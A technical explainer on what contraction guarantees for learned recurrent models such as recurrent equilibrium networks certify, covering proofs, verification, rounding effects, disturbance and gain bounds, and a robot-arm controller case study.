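# What a contraction guarantee on a learned recurrent model does and does not certify

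## Recurrent models, contraction, and how contraction is proved

A recurrent model has an internal state, which it updates at each time step from the previous state and the current input. It has the form x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)) and y(t) = g(x(t), u(t)), where x is the state, u the input and y the output. In recurrent neural networks, f and g are built from trained weights. Engineers use these networks to predict how a machine will respond to commands, to estimate quantities that no sensor measures, and to control robots. Some language models also contain recurrent layers.

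In a trained recurrent network, a small difference in the state can grow from step to step until two copies of the network, running on the same inputs, behave quite differently. Contraction rules this out by requiring that any two state trajectories under the same inputs approach each other exponentially fast. Several research groups have designed networks that are contracting whatever values training gives to the weights, which makes them attractive as learned components in machines such as drones or power converters. But the guarantee concerns the model's internal state, and how much it implies about the surrounding machine or the quality of the model's predictions depends on the exact definition of contraction.

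### A one-line example and the general definition

A simple example is a model whose state is a single number: x(t+1) = 0.8·tanh(x(t)) + u(t). The function tanh is an S-shaped curve with values between −1 and 1 and a slope between 0 and 1. If two copies of the model are in states a and b, then tanh(a) and tanh(b) differ by at most |a − b|. Both copies add the same input, so their next states differ by at most 0.8·|a − b|. After t steps, the distance between them is at most 0.8^t times the initial distance. This holds for every input sequence and every pair of starting states.

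If the two copies start at 5 and −5 with zero input, the bound on their distance after one step is 8. The actual distance is 1.6, because tanh is nearly flat that far from zero. The bound falls to about 1.07 after ten steps and about 0.12 after twenty.

If we change 0.8 to 1.5, the model is no longer contracting. With zero input it has resting points near 1.29 and −1.29. A copy that starts at 0.1 moves to the upper one, and a copy that starts at −0.1 moves to the lower one. Both states stay bounded, but they start 0.2 apart and settle about 2.6 apart.

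The general definition, as Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, state it, asks for two constants, K > 0 and α between 0 and 1 (1 excluded), such that for any two starting states a and b and any shared input sequence

|xᵃ(t) − xᵇ(t)| ≤ K·α^t·|a − b| for every t.

The bars denote Euclidean distance. α is the contraction rate, and K is the overshoot constant, the factor by which two trajectories may move apart before they converge. The one-line example has α = 0.8 and K = 1. A model with α = 0.999 is also contracting, but its bound takes about 700 steps to halve.

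The constant K matters as soon as the state has more than one component. *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning* (Manchester, Revay and Wang, 2021) uses a small linear model whose first component becomes 0.5x₁ + 2x₂ at each step while the second becomes 0. If two copies differ by 1 in the second component only, they differ by 2 in the first component one step later, and the difference then halves at every step. The model is contracting with α = 0.5, but K has to be a little over 4 because the distance can grow before it shrinks.

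### Contraction and the stability of a resting point

Contraction differs from the stability of an equilibrium, an older notion with which it is easily confused. An equilibrium is a state that the system never leaves as long as the input does not change. Engineers show that trajectories return to it by finding a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else, and decreasing along every trajectory. This method requires a known equilibrium, which may not exist when the input keeps changing. Contraction does not require one, because it compares two trajectories with each other. Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2025), in *R2DN*, give this as the reason for preferring contraction in models that must cope with starting states and operating conditions absent from the training data.

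The distinction does not matter for linear models, as Manchester and colleagues point out, because the difference between two trajectories with the same input obeys the same equation as a single trajectory with zero input. It can matter for nonlinear models. An example is x(t+1) = f(x(t)) + u(t), where f(x) is 0 up to x = 1, equals 0.9x from x = 1.1 onwards, and rises linearly between the two. With zero input, the state shrinks by at least a tenth at every step, so every trajectory converges exponentially to 0. If the input is instead held at 0.5, a copy that starts at 0 moves to 0.5 and stays there, while a copy that starts at 5 stays at 5, since 0.9·5 + 0.5 = 5. The two copies never converge, and the Lyapunov proof for zero input does not rule this out.

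A bounded state does not imply contraction either. Manchester and colleagues note that the state of a standard recurrent network with sigmoid activations always stays within a fixed interval but can still be chaotic there, with nearby trajectories separating rapidly. A contracting model under constant input, however, has exactly one resting point, and every trajectory converges to it.

The modern form of the idea in control theory comes from Winfried Lohmiller and Jean-Jacques Slotine, whose 1998 paper *On Contraction Analysis for Non-linear Systems* showed how to use the local behaviour of the equations to prove that trajectories converge to one another. Bullo, Coogan and colleagues, in *Advances in Contraction Theory for Robust Optimization, Control, and Neural Computation*, trace the idea further back, to Banach's work on fixed points and to later stability results by Demidovich and Krasovskii.

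### The standard proof

Ordinary distance can grow before it shrinks, which makes it awkward to reason about one step at a time, so proofs usually measure distance differently. Let Δx be the difference between the two states, and let V = Δx'PΔx, where the prime means transpose and P is a symmetric positive definite matrix, meaning that V is positive whenever Δx is not zero. V is a squared distance that gives some directions more weight than others, and P is called the metric. In the two-component example, let P have 1 and 16 on its diagonal, so that V = Δx₁² + 16Δx₂². A difference of 1 in the second component, which at first grows in ordinary distance, has V = 16, then 4 after one step and 1 after two. A short calculation shows that V falls by at least half at every step for every possible difference.

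A contraction proof for a neural network can start from the simple recurrent model x(t+1) = Ax(t) + B₁w(t) + B₂u(t). Here w = σ(v) is the vector of neuron outputs, v = C₁x + D₁₂u is the vector of neuron inputs, and σ is an activation function with slope between 0 and 1, such as tanh or ReLU. Constant bias terms may be added anywhere. When two trajectories with the same input are subtracted, the inputs and biases cancel, which leaves Δx(t+1) = AΔx(t) + B₁Δw(t).

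Because of the slope limit, the change in output Δwᵢ of each neuron i lies between 0 and the change in input Δvᵢ, so the product Δwᵢ(Δvᵢ − Δwᵢ) is never negative. The sum of these products, each multiplied by a positive number 2λᵢ, is Γ, which is therefore never negative either.

Then demand that α²V(t) − V(t+1) − Γ ≥ 0 for all vectors Δx and Δw, including combinations that the network could never produce. The left side is a quadratic expression in Δx and Δw, so the demand is equivalent to a single matrix inequality in the weights (semicolons separate the rows, and Λ is the diagonal matrix of the λᵢ):

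[α²P, −C₁'Λ ; −ΛC₁, 2Λ] − [A, B₁]'P[A, B₁] ≥ 0,

where "≥ 0" means that the matrix has no negative eigenvalue. If some P and Λ satisfy it, then V(t+1) ≤ α²V(t) − Γ ≤ α²V(t), and after t steps V is at most α^(2t) times its starting value. Taking square roots and converting back to ordinary distance gives the definition, with K equal to the square root of the largest eigenvalue of P divided by the smallest. The pair P and Λ is the certificate: anyone who has it can check the inequality without repeating the search that found it.

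The one-line example satisfies the condition with P = 1 and λ = 0.64, which recovers α = 0.8. The matrix is [0.64, −0.64 ; −0.64, 0.64], and its quadratic form, 0.64(Δx − Δw)², cannot be negative.

The quality of the bound also depends on the choice of P. With weights 1 and 16, the two-component example gets α ≈ 0.71 and K = 4. Raising the 16 to 100 improves the rate to about 0.54 but increases K to 10. Published values of α can bound either the distance or its square. In the appendix of Revay and colleagues, the final step is V(t+1) ≤ αV(t), so α bounds the squared distance, and a value of 0.81 corresponds to a rate of 0.9 on distance. Shakib (2025), in *State dimension reduction of recurrent equilibrium networks with contraction and robustness preservation*, uses α² in the matrix inequality, as above, so α there bounds the distance itself.

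The test is sufficient but not necessary. A network can be contracting even if no P satisfies the test, because the test covers every activation function with slopes between 0 and 1 at once and requires a single P for the whole state space, whereas Lohmiller and Slotine let the metric vary with the state.

### Building the property into the weights

For fixed weights, finding P and Λ is a convex problem that standard solvers handle reliably at moderate size. Training is harder because the weights change, and even the set of stable linear models is not convex. Manchester and colleagues take the matrix from the two-component example and its mirror image, with the components' roles swapped. Both have spectral radius 0.5 (the largest magnitude of any eigenvalue, which must be below 1 for stability), but their average has spectral radius 1.25 and is unstable. An optimizer that steps from one stable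 model towards another can therefore pass through unstable ones. Checking a matrix inequality at every training step is also slow for large networks.

The recurrent equilibrium network (REN), which Revay and colleagues introduced in 2021, avoids the check by using a direct parameterization, a formula that turns any list of real numbers into weights with the guaranteed property. The simplest example is a linear model with one state, x(t+1) = A·x(t). For any real 2×2 matrix X, the matrix H = X'X + εI, where I is the identity matrix and ε is a small positive constant, is positive definite because X'X has no negative eigenvalues. Setting A = 2H₁₂/(H₁₁ + H₂₂) then gives |A| < 1, because |H₁₂| is less than the geometric mean of H₁₁ and H₂₂, which is at most their arithmetic mean. The model therefore remains stable whatever values an optimizer gives X.

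The full construction does the same with bigger blocks. Revay and colleagues rewrite the state equation with an extra invertible matrix E in front of x(t+1). The contraction condition then requires one large matrix, whose blocks are the rescaled weights or simple sums of them, to be positive definite. They set that matrix equal to X'X + εI and compute the weights from its blocks. The metric P comes from the same blocks, so training a REN also produces the metric that certifies its contraction. The input weights B₂ and D₁₂ and the output matrices do not appear in the condition and stay free. For a REN with 75 state variables and 150 neurons, X is a 300×300 matrix, which accounts for 90,000 of the model's roughly 118,000 parameters.

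The formula works for every X, so a REN with random, untrained weights is exactly as contracting as a trained one. The guarantee therefore can't be used to tell whether training succeeded. Revay and colleagues use this property when they draw random RENs, keep their internal dynamics fixed, and fit only the output layer.

The "equilibrium" in the name refers to a layer of the REN in which neuron outputs may depend on one another within a single time step, through the equation w = σ(D₁₁w + C₁x + D₁₂u + b). The term D₁₁ lets the network imitate deep feedforward networks and many other models. It changes the block 2Λ in the matrix inequality to 2Λ − ΛD₁₁ − D₁₁'Λ, and requiring this block to be positive definite also ensures that the equation has exactly one solution. A computer has to solve the equation at every step, generally by an iterative method. An acyclic version, in which D₁₁ has nonzero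 entries only below its diagonal, needs no iteration because each neuron depends only on earlier ones and can be computed in order.

The R2DN (robust recurrent deep network) of Barbara and colleagues was designed to avoid computing neurons one after another, which is slow on graphics processors. They set D₁₁ to zero and replace the activation function with a feedforward network that is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that its outputs never differ by more than its inputs do. The linear part of the model shrinks differences on their way back to the network's input, so a difference shrinks each time it travels round the loop. This argument is the classical small-gain theorem. The linear part has a direct parameterization much like the REN's, and many 1-Lipschitz designs already exist for the network, including some that resemble transformers. On five test tasks, an R2DN ran between 14.5 and 45.7 times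 faster than an acyclic REN with a similar number of parameters. On one of them, modelling the vibrations of an F-16 airframe, the time per step fell from 283 to 12.6 microseconds. Accuracy was broadly similar, though slightly worse on two tasks.

A matrix condition for contraction that is stricter than necessary excludes usable networks. *Contracting Neural Networks* (Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues, 2026) derives sharp conditions for two classical architectures, the firing-rate network and the Hopfield network. It also shows how much stricter earlier tests were because they allowed for activation functions with slopes anywhere from −1 to 1, although the common ones never slope downwards.

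For a single continuous-time neuron, dx/dt = −x + tanh(w·x), the contraction condition depends on what we assume about the activation's slope. If the activation may increase or decrease, contraction requires |w| < 1. If it only increases, any w < 1 is enough, even −10, because a negative weight then only pulls states together. For weight matrices, Gokhale and colleagues prove that the set admitted for increasing activations contains the set admitted for activations that may also decrease, and that the continuous-time set contains the discrete-time one. They also give a formula that produces exactly the weight matrices that satisfy the continuous-time condition for increasing activations. A companion paper, *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* (2026), extends the conditions to interconnected systems and to recurrent networks on graphs.

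### Three grades of evidence

A REN or an R2DN is contracting by construction, for all weights, all states and all inputs. People also use "contracting" on weaker grounds, so readers cannot tell from the word alone which grounds apply.

One weaker ground is verification over a stated region. The network is trained in the ordinary way, perhaps with a penalty that encourages contraction, and a program then proves that the contraction inequality holds at every point in some box of states. In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026), Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov trained a controller for a simulated quadrotor drone with ten state variables, together with a metric that varies over the state space. The contracting system is the drone and its controller together. At each state, contraction depends on the eigenvalues of a 10×10 matrix. For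 each entry of the matrix, the software computes an interval guaranteed to contain its value everywhere in the box, and then finds the worst matrix compatible with those intervals. Trying every combination of interval endpoints would take 2^100 checks, but a theorem about interval matrices reduces this to 2^10, or 1,024.

The verified box covers positions from −10 to 10 and velocities from −5 to 5 on each axis, roll and pitch angles up to 22.5 degrees, yaw up to 90 degrees, and thrust within a third of the drone's weight. Training and verification together took under eleven minutes on a desktop computer. The guaranteed convergence is slow, since the bound halves about every seven units of time. The bounds on the metric also allow an overshoot by a factor of up to about seven.

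More importantly, the researchers did not prove that the box is forward invariant, meaning that a trajectory starting inside never leaves. Their bound applies only while the two trajectories, and the shortest path between them under the metric, stay inside. In their simulations, some trajectories left the box and the controller brought them back, but the proof does not guarantee this return. They do prove convergence to a planned trajectory when the drone starts within a tube of fixed radius around the plan and the whole tube lies inside the box.

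A failed verification is weak evidence that a system does not contract, because interval arithmetic treats repeated occurrences of a quantity as if they varied independently. Harapanahalli and colleagues give a one-dimensional example with two algebraically identical expressions that must be shown to be nonpositive. Interval arithmetic bounds the first between −5.75 and 1.5, which is inconclusive, and the second between −5 and 0, which proves it. *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning* (Davydov, 2025) demonstrates an earlier method on an inverted pendulum. That method uses a simpler eigenvalue test that rejects some matrices it should accept.

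Estimation from sampled trajectories is the weakest basis for claiming contraction. *Learning Stability Certificates from Data* (Boffi, Tu and colleagues, 2020) treats the case where the system's equations are unknown and the only data are recordings from randomly drawn starting states. The method fits a metric that satisfies the contraction condition, with some margin, along all n recorded trajectories, and then bounds the probability that a new trajectory violates the condition. Up to logarithmic factors, the bound falls like k/n, where k is the effective number of parameters in the family of candidate metrics. Under further assumptions, the paper converts this probability into a limit on the volume of states where the metric fails. The probability bound applies only if the new trajectory's starting state comes from the same distribution as the recorded ones, so it does not cover a system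 whose users start it from a different distribution.

Sampling without such a bound is also common and can help check stronger claims. *Provable State Estimation with Recurrent Models* (2026) presents a "Contracting GRU", a modified standard recurrent cell, as contracting by construction for all states and inputs. It gives −2.5 as an upper bound on the eigenvalue that must be negative. If that bound held, the eigenvalue would always be −2.5 or lower, but over 26,888 time steps along eight validation trajectories it averaged −2.18 and was never below −2.5. The measurements are still well below zero, so they support contraction along those trajectories. The claim for all states and inputs looks less secure. The cell's update is −2.5z plus a product of two functions of the state z, and the slope of that product adds to −2.5. Unless something limits the weights inside the product, a large enough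 weight makes the total slope positive.

### What can void a built-in proof

A built-in guarantee is a theorem about formulas in exact arithmetic, but the program that runs on a chip rounds its results. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that neural network verifiers in general have this problem, because they prove properties of the full-precision network while the deployed one rounds every operation. For example, in double-precision arithmetic with downward rounding, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 gives 0 instead of 1.

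Mild rounding of the state does limited harm to a contracting model. Suppose the one-line example, with zero input, rounds its state to the nearest tenth after each step. From 0.2 the next state should be 0.158, which rounds back to 0.2, while a copy at 0 stays at 0. The two stay 0.2 apart, so strictly speaking contraction has failed, but the gap is small. According to *Quantizing Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026), if each step is off by at most ε and the rounded map still contracts with factor L, the resting point moves by at most ε/(1 − L). With ε = 0.05 and L = 0.8, that gives 0.05/0.2 = 0.25. The bound is guaranteed only under those conditions. In that paper's experiments, the displacement was small with 8-bit numbers and catastrophic with the coarsest 4-bit scheme.

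Rounding the weights is more dangerous, since it can break the inequality that the contraction guarantee depends on. *Quantizing Small-Scale State-Space Models for Edge AI* (2025) describes how this happens in models that multiply each state component by a complex number at every step. Stability requires each multiplier to lie inside the unit circle, but rounding can move a multiplier to a representable number outside it. For example, rounding both parts of 0.7 + 0.65i to the nearest quarter gives 0.75 + 0.75i, which raises the magnitude from 0.955 to 1.06. Over 100 steps, the original multiplier shrinks a difference in that state component to about a hundredth of its size, while the rounded one enlarges it by a factor of about 360.

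Implicit layers like those in RENs can fail in the same way. In *Quantization Robustness of Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks*, Li, Leong and Chaffey (2026) found that three- and four-bit versions of a trained network diverged while versions with five bits or more converged, as their theory predicted. The remedy is a single check on how much rounding changes the weights. Training with rounding restored provable convergence at four bits.

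The program that checks a certificate also rounds. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks* (2025) reports that an existing certifier computed a sensitivity bound of exactly 0 for a toy network with two tiny weights, although the network is highly non-robust. The constant ε in the REN construction offers some margin against such errors if it is larger than they are.

Solving an implicit layer only approximately creates a separate problem, because the proof assumes that w = σ(v) holds exactly. An iterative solver stops when the remaining error falls below a tolerance or when it runs out of time. If the error shifts the next state by a bounded amount, the effect resembles rounding, and trajectories converge only to within some distance of each other. The problem is worse if the program saves time by starting each solve from the previous step's answer and then stops early.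 What remains of that answer acts as extra memory, which the proof does not include in the state. The acyclic REN and the R2DN avoid the problem because they have no such solver.

Continuous-time models raise a similar issue, because a digital computer must simulate them in steps. The neuron with w = −10 is contracting in continuous time. But if it is simulated with the forward Euler method and a step of 0.5, each step multiplies the difference between two trajectories near zero by about −4.5, so the simulation is not contracting.

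If weights are changed after training, a direct parameterization guarantees contraction only as long as every change goes through its formula. If someone exports A, B₁ and C₁ from a trained REN and then fine-tunes them directly, prunes small entries or averages two models, the theorem no longer covers the result. The pair of stable matrices with an unstable average shows how averaging can fail. Averaging the underlying X matrices instead would preserve the guarantee, since any X is valid. Exported weights can also be edited safely by using the certificate. Shakib shrinks the state of a trained REN to any chosen size with a projection built from its metric P, and proves that the smaller model satisfies the same contraction condition at the same rate, though its accuracy depends on how far the state is shrunk.

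## What contraction guarantees: fading initial conditions and bounded response to disturbances

The definition of contraction compares two copies of a model that receive the same inputs. Engineers run only one copy and want to know how far off its state can be if they guessed its starting value or something disturbed it during the run. If the second copy represents the correct trajectory, contraction bounds the error in both cases.

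### How fast the starting state fades

In the one-line model x(t+1) = 0.8·tanh(x(t)) + u(t), with α = 0.8 and K = 1, two copies that start 10 apart and receive the same inputs are at most 10·0.8^20 ≈ 0.12 apart after 20 steps, whatever those inputs are. Suppose the correct starting state is 3, but an engineer who doesn't know this starts the model at −7. After 20 steps, the state is within 0.12 of where the correct start would have put it. Manchester and colleagues recommend contraction for learned models partly for this reason, since starting states are rarely known.

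By the same formula, a difference of size D falls below a tolerance δ after at most ln(K·D/δ)/ln(1/α) steps, rounded up. Shrinking a difference from 10 to 0.01 takes the one-line model at most 31 steps, while a model with α = 0.999 may need about 6,900. The overshoot constant K matters much less here because it is inside a logarithm. Increasing K from 1 to 4 raises the one-line model's bound from 31 steps to 38.

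Everything in the starting state fades, including information a designer might want to keep. The non-contracting version of the model, with 1.5 in place of 0.8, can store one bit for as long as its input stays at zero, because its starting state determines which of its two resting points it reaches. A contracting model cannot do this. It can only keep the information available by receiving it again through its inputs, or keep it for longer by having an α so close to 1 that it fades slowly.

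### One settled state under a constant input

If the input stays constant, a contracting model converges to the same state wherever it starts. Let s be the distance that the first step moves the state. Contraction applies to two copies of the model started at x(0) and x(1), so the second step moves the state by at most K·α·s, the third by at most K·α²·s, and so on. These movements add up to at most K·s/(1 − α), which is finite, so the state converges to a fixed point. There cannot be a second fixed point, because copies started at the two points would stay the same distance apart, and contraction requires that distance to shrink to zero.

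For K = 1 this is Banach's fixed-point theorem, which Davydov and Bullo (2024) state for discrete-time systems in *Perspectives on Contractivity in Control, Optimization, and Learning*. A larger K makes no essential difference, because a map that shrinks distances only after several steps is an ordinary contraction under some equivalent metric (*Online Optimisation for Online Learning and Control*, 2019).

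With a constant input of 0.1, the one-line model settles at about 0.412 from any starting state. An engineer can also use the sum in the proof to bound how far the model is from settling. If a step moves the state by 0.01, the resting point lies within 0.01/(1 − 0.8) = 0.05 of the state before that step.

A contracting model with a periodic input settles into a single cycle with the same period. *Regularized Model Predictive Control via Contractivity and Implicit Lur'e Analysis* (2026) proves this for linear systems under a periodic feedback law that makes them contracting. If the input to the one-line model alternates between 0.5 and −0.5, the state ends up alternating between about 0.281 and −0.281.

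When the input drifts, the resting point moves with it and the state lags behind. Bullo and colleagues bound this lag for continuous-time systems, and a similar bound holds in discrete time. If the input changes by at most v per step, and a unit change in the input changes the next state by at most L, then the resting point moves by at most L·v/(1 − α) per step and the lag settles to at most L·v/(1 − α)². With α = 0.8, L = 1 and v = 0.01, that is 0.25. A linear model with these values of α and L eventually lags by exactly 0.25 when its input rises by 0.01 per step.

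### Brief and lasting disturbances

A disturbance is anything that shifts the next state away from the value the equations give, such as a rounding error, a sensor fault or a change in the input. In the one-line model, let d(t) be the distance between a disturbed copy and an undisturbed one, and w the size of the largest disturbance at any step. Each step shrinks the distance by at least a fifth, and the disturbance adds at most w, so d(t+1) ≤ 0.8·d(t) + w.

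If the input is off by 0.1 for a single step, the state is off by at most 0.1 at the next step, then 0.08, then 0.064, and about 0.011 ten steps after the first state error. Even the effect of a one-off shift of 100 falls below 0.01 within 42 steps.

If the input stays off by 0.1, each step adds up to 0.1 of new error, while the old error shrinks to at most 0.8 of its size. Starting from zero, the bound on the distance is 0.1 after one step, 0.18 after two, 0.34 after five and 0.45 after ten, and it approaches 0.1/(1 − 0.8) = 0.5. The error stays bounded but does not go away while the inputs differ. For example, a copy with a constant input of 0.1 rests at 0.412, while a copy with zero input rests at 0.

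The limit of 0.5 covers the worst case over all states. Inputs of −0.05 and 0.05 lead to resting points 0.467 apart, which is close to the limit. Inputs of 2 and 2.1 lead to resting points only about 0.101 apart, because tanh is nearly flat there and little error carries over from one step to the next.

For K above 1 the step-by-step argument breaks down, since applying the factor K at every step would make it compound. The proof instead follows each disturbance separately. Take one trajectory in which the disturbances stop just before step k and another in which they stop just after it. The two agree up to step k, then differ by the disturbance w(k), and from then on obey the same equations with the same inputs, so by step t they differ by at most K·α^(t−1−k)·|w(k)|. Adding these contributions, and the one from the starting states, gives

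|x(t) − x*(t)| ≤ K·α^t·|x(0) − x*(0)| + K·w/(1 − α),

where x* is the undisturbed trajectory. *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control* (2021) sets up its discrete-time result differently, with a continuous family of trajectories in which a parameter scales the disturbance from zero to its full size.

The factor 1/(1 − α) is 5 for the one-line model, 100 for α = 0.99 and 1,000 for α = 0.999. The guarantee for a model that contracts very slowly is valid but of little practical use, because at α = 0.999 a lasting disturbance of 0.1 could move the state by 100.

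*React to Surprises* (Barbara, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a version that also covers disturbances that shrink over time. If the disturbance has a constant part and a part that fades exponentially, only the constant part leaves a lasting effect. The rest fades at the slower of the model's rate and the disturbance's. For the one-line model and a disturbance of 0.1·0.9^t, the bound rises to about 0.27 after six steps and falls to about 0.015 after 40.

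Their lemma allows the disturbance to depend on the state, so it applies to modelling errors as well as external noise. But it requires a bound on the disturbance's size, which contraction does not provide. For example, the linear model x(t+1) = 0.8·x(t) is contracting, but adding a disturbance of 0.3·x(t) gives x(t+1) = 1.1·x(t), which diverges.

### The overshoot constant and the metric

The constant K multiplies both terms of the bound, which can matter a lot when ordinary distances grow before they shrink. For example, suppose two copies of the model x(t+1) = A·x(t) + u(t), with A = [0.9, 1; 0, 0.9], receive the same inputs but start with states that differ by 1 in the second coordinate only. That difference shrinks by a tenth at every step, but it also feeds into the first coordinate, where the copies differ by t·0.9^(t−1) after t steps. The first-coordinate difference is 1 after one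 step and 3.28 after five, and it peaks at 3.87 after nine and ten. It does not fall back below 1 until step 35, and after 100 steps it is about 0.003.

The eigenvalues of A, both 0.9, do not indicate this growth. *Computing the Kreiss Constant of a Matrix* (2019) points out that the spectral radius describes long-run behavior but gives no information about the transient. Changing the 1 in the top right corner of A to 1,000 raises the peak to about 3,874 without changing the eigenvalues. *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) notes more generally that powers of a matrix can grow arbitrarily large before they decay.

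The Kreiss constant measures the size of such transients. It is the largest value of (|z| − 1) times the norm of (zI − A)⁻¹ over complex numbers z outside the unit circle. The peak growth of a matrix with n rows is at least this constant and at most e·n times it, where e ≈ 2.718. For A, the constant is about 2.6, so the peak is between 2.6 and about 14. The actual peak, over all starting differences, is about 3.91. *Inertia-Sensitive Kreiss Bounds for $J$-Selfadjoint Matrices* (2026) credits this theorem to Kreiss's 1962 work on numerical simulation and the linear dependence on n to Tadmor in 1981.

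This growth does not appear in distances measured with a suitable metric P. Davydov and Bullo state that a step of a linear model multiplies every P-weighted distance by at most α exactly when A'PA ≤ α²P. *Generalization in Supervised Learning Through Riemannian Contraction* (2022) writes P as T'T and uses the condition number of T, the ratio of its largest to its smallest stretching factor, as K in the disturbance bound. The standard contraction proof gives the same K.

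For the matrix A, a metric with 1 and p on its diagonal gives K = √p, and a larger p again allows a faster rate. The last column of the table shows the bound on how far a lasting disturbance of size 0.1 can move the state.

| Rate α | Weight p | Overshoot constant K | Bound K·0.1/(1 − α) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 2,528 | 50.3 | 56 |
| 0.93 | 287 | 16.9 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 105 | 10.3 | 21 |
| 0.99 | 34 | 5.8 | 58 |

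No K gives a rate of exactly 0.9, because t·0.9^(t−1) eventually exceeds every fixed multiple of 0.9^t. The smallest disturbance bound in the table is 21, while a lasting disturbance of 0.1 in the second coordinate actually moves the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 1. In a one-coordinate linear model with the factor 0.9, the same disturbance moves the state by only 1. A published rate is therefore hard to interpret without its K, and a designer who picks the metric with the fastest rate may get a poor disturbance bound.

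### Contraction and incremental gain

The bounds so far concern the state, but users of a model generally see its output, y(t) = g(x(t), u(t)). The incremental gain γ limits how much the output can change when the input changes. Its definition compares two runs that start from the same state and receive different input sequences. The size of the input difference is the square root of the sum of the squared differences at each step, and the size of the output difference is calculated the same way. The gain is at most γ if the output difference never exceeds γ times the input difference, for any pair of input sequences and any number of steps.

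If the one-line model outputs its state, its gain is at most 5. This follows from |Δx(t+1)| ≤ 0.8·|Δx(t)| + |Δu(t)|. Call the total state difference X and the total input difference U, both computed as above. Then X ≤ 0.8·X + U, so X ≤ 5·U.

If the model instead outputs 1,000 times its state, the state equation stays the same, so α is still 0.8, K is still 1 and the proof of contraction is unchanged. But the bound on the gain is now 5,000, and constant inputs of 0 and 0.1 lead to outputs that settle 412 apart. The same can happen in a REN, because its contraction condition does not constrain the output matrices.

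Revay and colleagues prove that every contracting REN has some finite gain. Their condition for a gain of at most γ is the contraction condition plus terms that involve the input and output weights and shrink as γ grows. The contraction condition is a strict inequality, so it still holds with the extra terms added if γ is large enough. The theorem does not limit how large that γ has to be.

For other models, contraction does not guarantee even a finite gain. The model x(t+1) = 0.8·tanh(x(t)) + u(t)² contracts with α = 0.8 and K = 1, but changing its input from 100 to 100.1 changes its next state by about 20, and the effect of a 0.1 change grows without limit as the inputs get larger. A low gain does not imply contraction either. If 0.8 is replaced by 1.5 and the output is always zero, the gain is 0, but with zero input the state can settle at either of two points.

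A designer who wants a particular limit therefore has to impose it. Training rewards accurate predictions on the training data, and nothing in that objective stops the gain from becoming very large. Manchester and colleagues present the gain bound as a separate matrix inequality that goes beyond contraction. In one common form, it requires the metric-weighted distance V = Δx'PΔx to satisfy

V(t+1) − V(t) ≤ γ·|Δu(t)|² − (1/γ)·|Δy(t)|².

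When both copies start in the same state, V starts at zero, and it can never be negative. Adding the inequality over all steps therefore shows that the sum of squared output differences is at most γ² times the sum of squared input differences. Making the output 1,000 times larger multiplies the inequality's last term by a million, so a P that satisfied the inequality before will generally fail at the same γ. The direct parameterization of Revay and colleagues can also build in this condition, so that the designer picks γ before training and every setting of the free parameters satisfies the condition. In their tests on aircraft vibration data, a smaller γ reduced accuracy.

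If the two starting states also differ, the gain inequality needs an extra term. *Robustly Invertible Nonlinear Dynamics and the BiLipREN* (Zhang, Wang and Manchester, 2025) shows that a starting difference adds at most K/√(1 − α²) times its size to the total state difference, or 1.67 times its size for the one-line model. The paper also requires a lower limit on how much the outputs differ when the inputs do, so that the input can be recovered from the output. An upper limit alone would admit a model that ignores its input, which has zero gain.

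The gain γ limits the total difference in outputs over time, relative to the total difference in inputs. If the inputs differ by 0.1 at every step, the outputs differ by at most 0.1·γ in root mean square, though the difference at a single step may be larger. γ also depends on the units. Recording an input torque in newton-millimetres instead of newton-metres multiplies the input values by 1,000 and divides γ by 1,000.

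### A robot controller with both guarantees

Schulze, Shenoy and colleagues, in *BoBDeLaN* (November 2026), list contraction and a bounded gain as two requirements for a robot controller and build in both. Their robot, a seven-joint Franka Panda arm, has to move objects of unknown weight. The controller plans each short stretch of motion with a physical model of the arm plus a learned correction for whatever the arm is holding. A recurrent encoder infers the correction's settings from recent joint positions, velocities and torque errors, and summarises them in ten numbers called the context. An earlier version used an LSTM, a common recurrent network with no built-in limit on its sensitivity, so measurement noise could change the context and, through it, the commanded torques.

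The new encoder is a REN with a prescribed gain of 0.5. The software first divides each measurement channel by its standard deviation in the training data, so that this gain has a definite meaning across different physical units. It then applies two identical low-pass filters in a row, each with a bandwidth of 2 Hz, because a single gain bound treats slow and fast changes alike and the designers wanted the encoder to respond to a new payload but ignore rapid jitter. At the robot's 50 measurements per second, the filters let through about 80% of a 1 Hz oscillation, 14% at 5 Hz and 4% at 10 Hz, calculated from the filter formula. They take about 0.3 seconds to pass on 90% of a sudden change.

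Schulze and colleagues use these pieces to prove that the total change in the context is at most 0.5 times the total change in the filtered, normalized measurements, if the filters and the network start in the same states. For a 5 Hz oscillation with an amplitude of half a standard deviation, this limits the long-run root-mean-square change in the context to about 0.025. Extending the bound to the torque predictions requires a limit on how much the correction network's output can change with the context. The architecture does not enforce such a limit, and the team estimated it only from sampled data, so their torque limits are unproven reference values.

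To test sensitivity, artificial oscillations between 0.2 and 24 Hz were added to recordings from 12 real runs. The REN's response fell off at high frequencies, while the LSTM's peaked near 5 Hz although it used the same filters. In simulation, over 600 runs with payloads the networks had not seen, the REN had lower median torque error than the LSTM (1.55 against 1.86 newton-metres) and smoother commands, but higher position error (0.029 against 0.018 radians). Without a learned correction, the controller's position error was much higher, at 0.066 radians.

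The real arm had to pick up and place a 3 kg dumbbell and then a 2 kg one in 26 seconds. In some runs, the team added 5 Hz and 10 Hz oscillations to the torque signals the encoder received for five of the joints.

| Controller | Position error (rad) | Velocity error (rad/s) | Torque error (Nm) | Acceleration (rad/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learned correction | 0.033 | 0.048 | 2.97 | 0.82 |
| LSTM | 0.015 | 0.071 | 1.85 | 2.35 |
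| REN | 0.026 | 0.042 | 0.97 | 1.13 |
| LSTM, oscillations added | 0.018 | 0.317 | 4.00 | 13.78 |
| REN, oscillations added | 0.025 | 0.055 | 1.31 | 1.70 |

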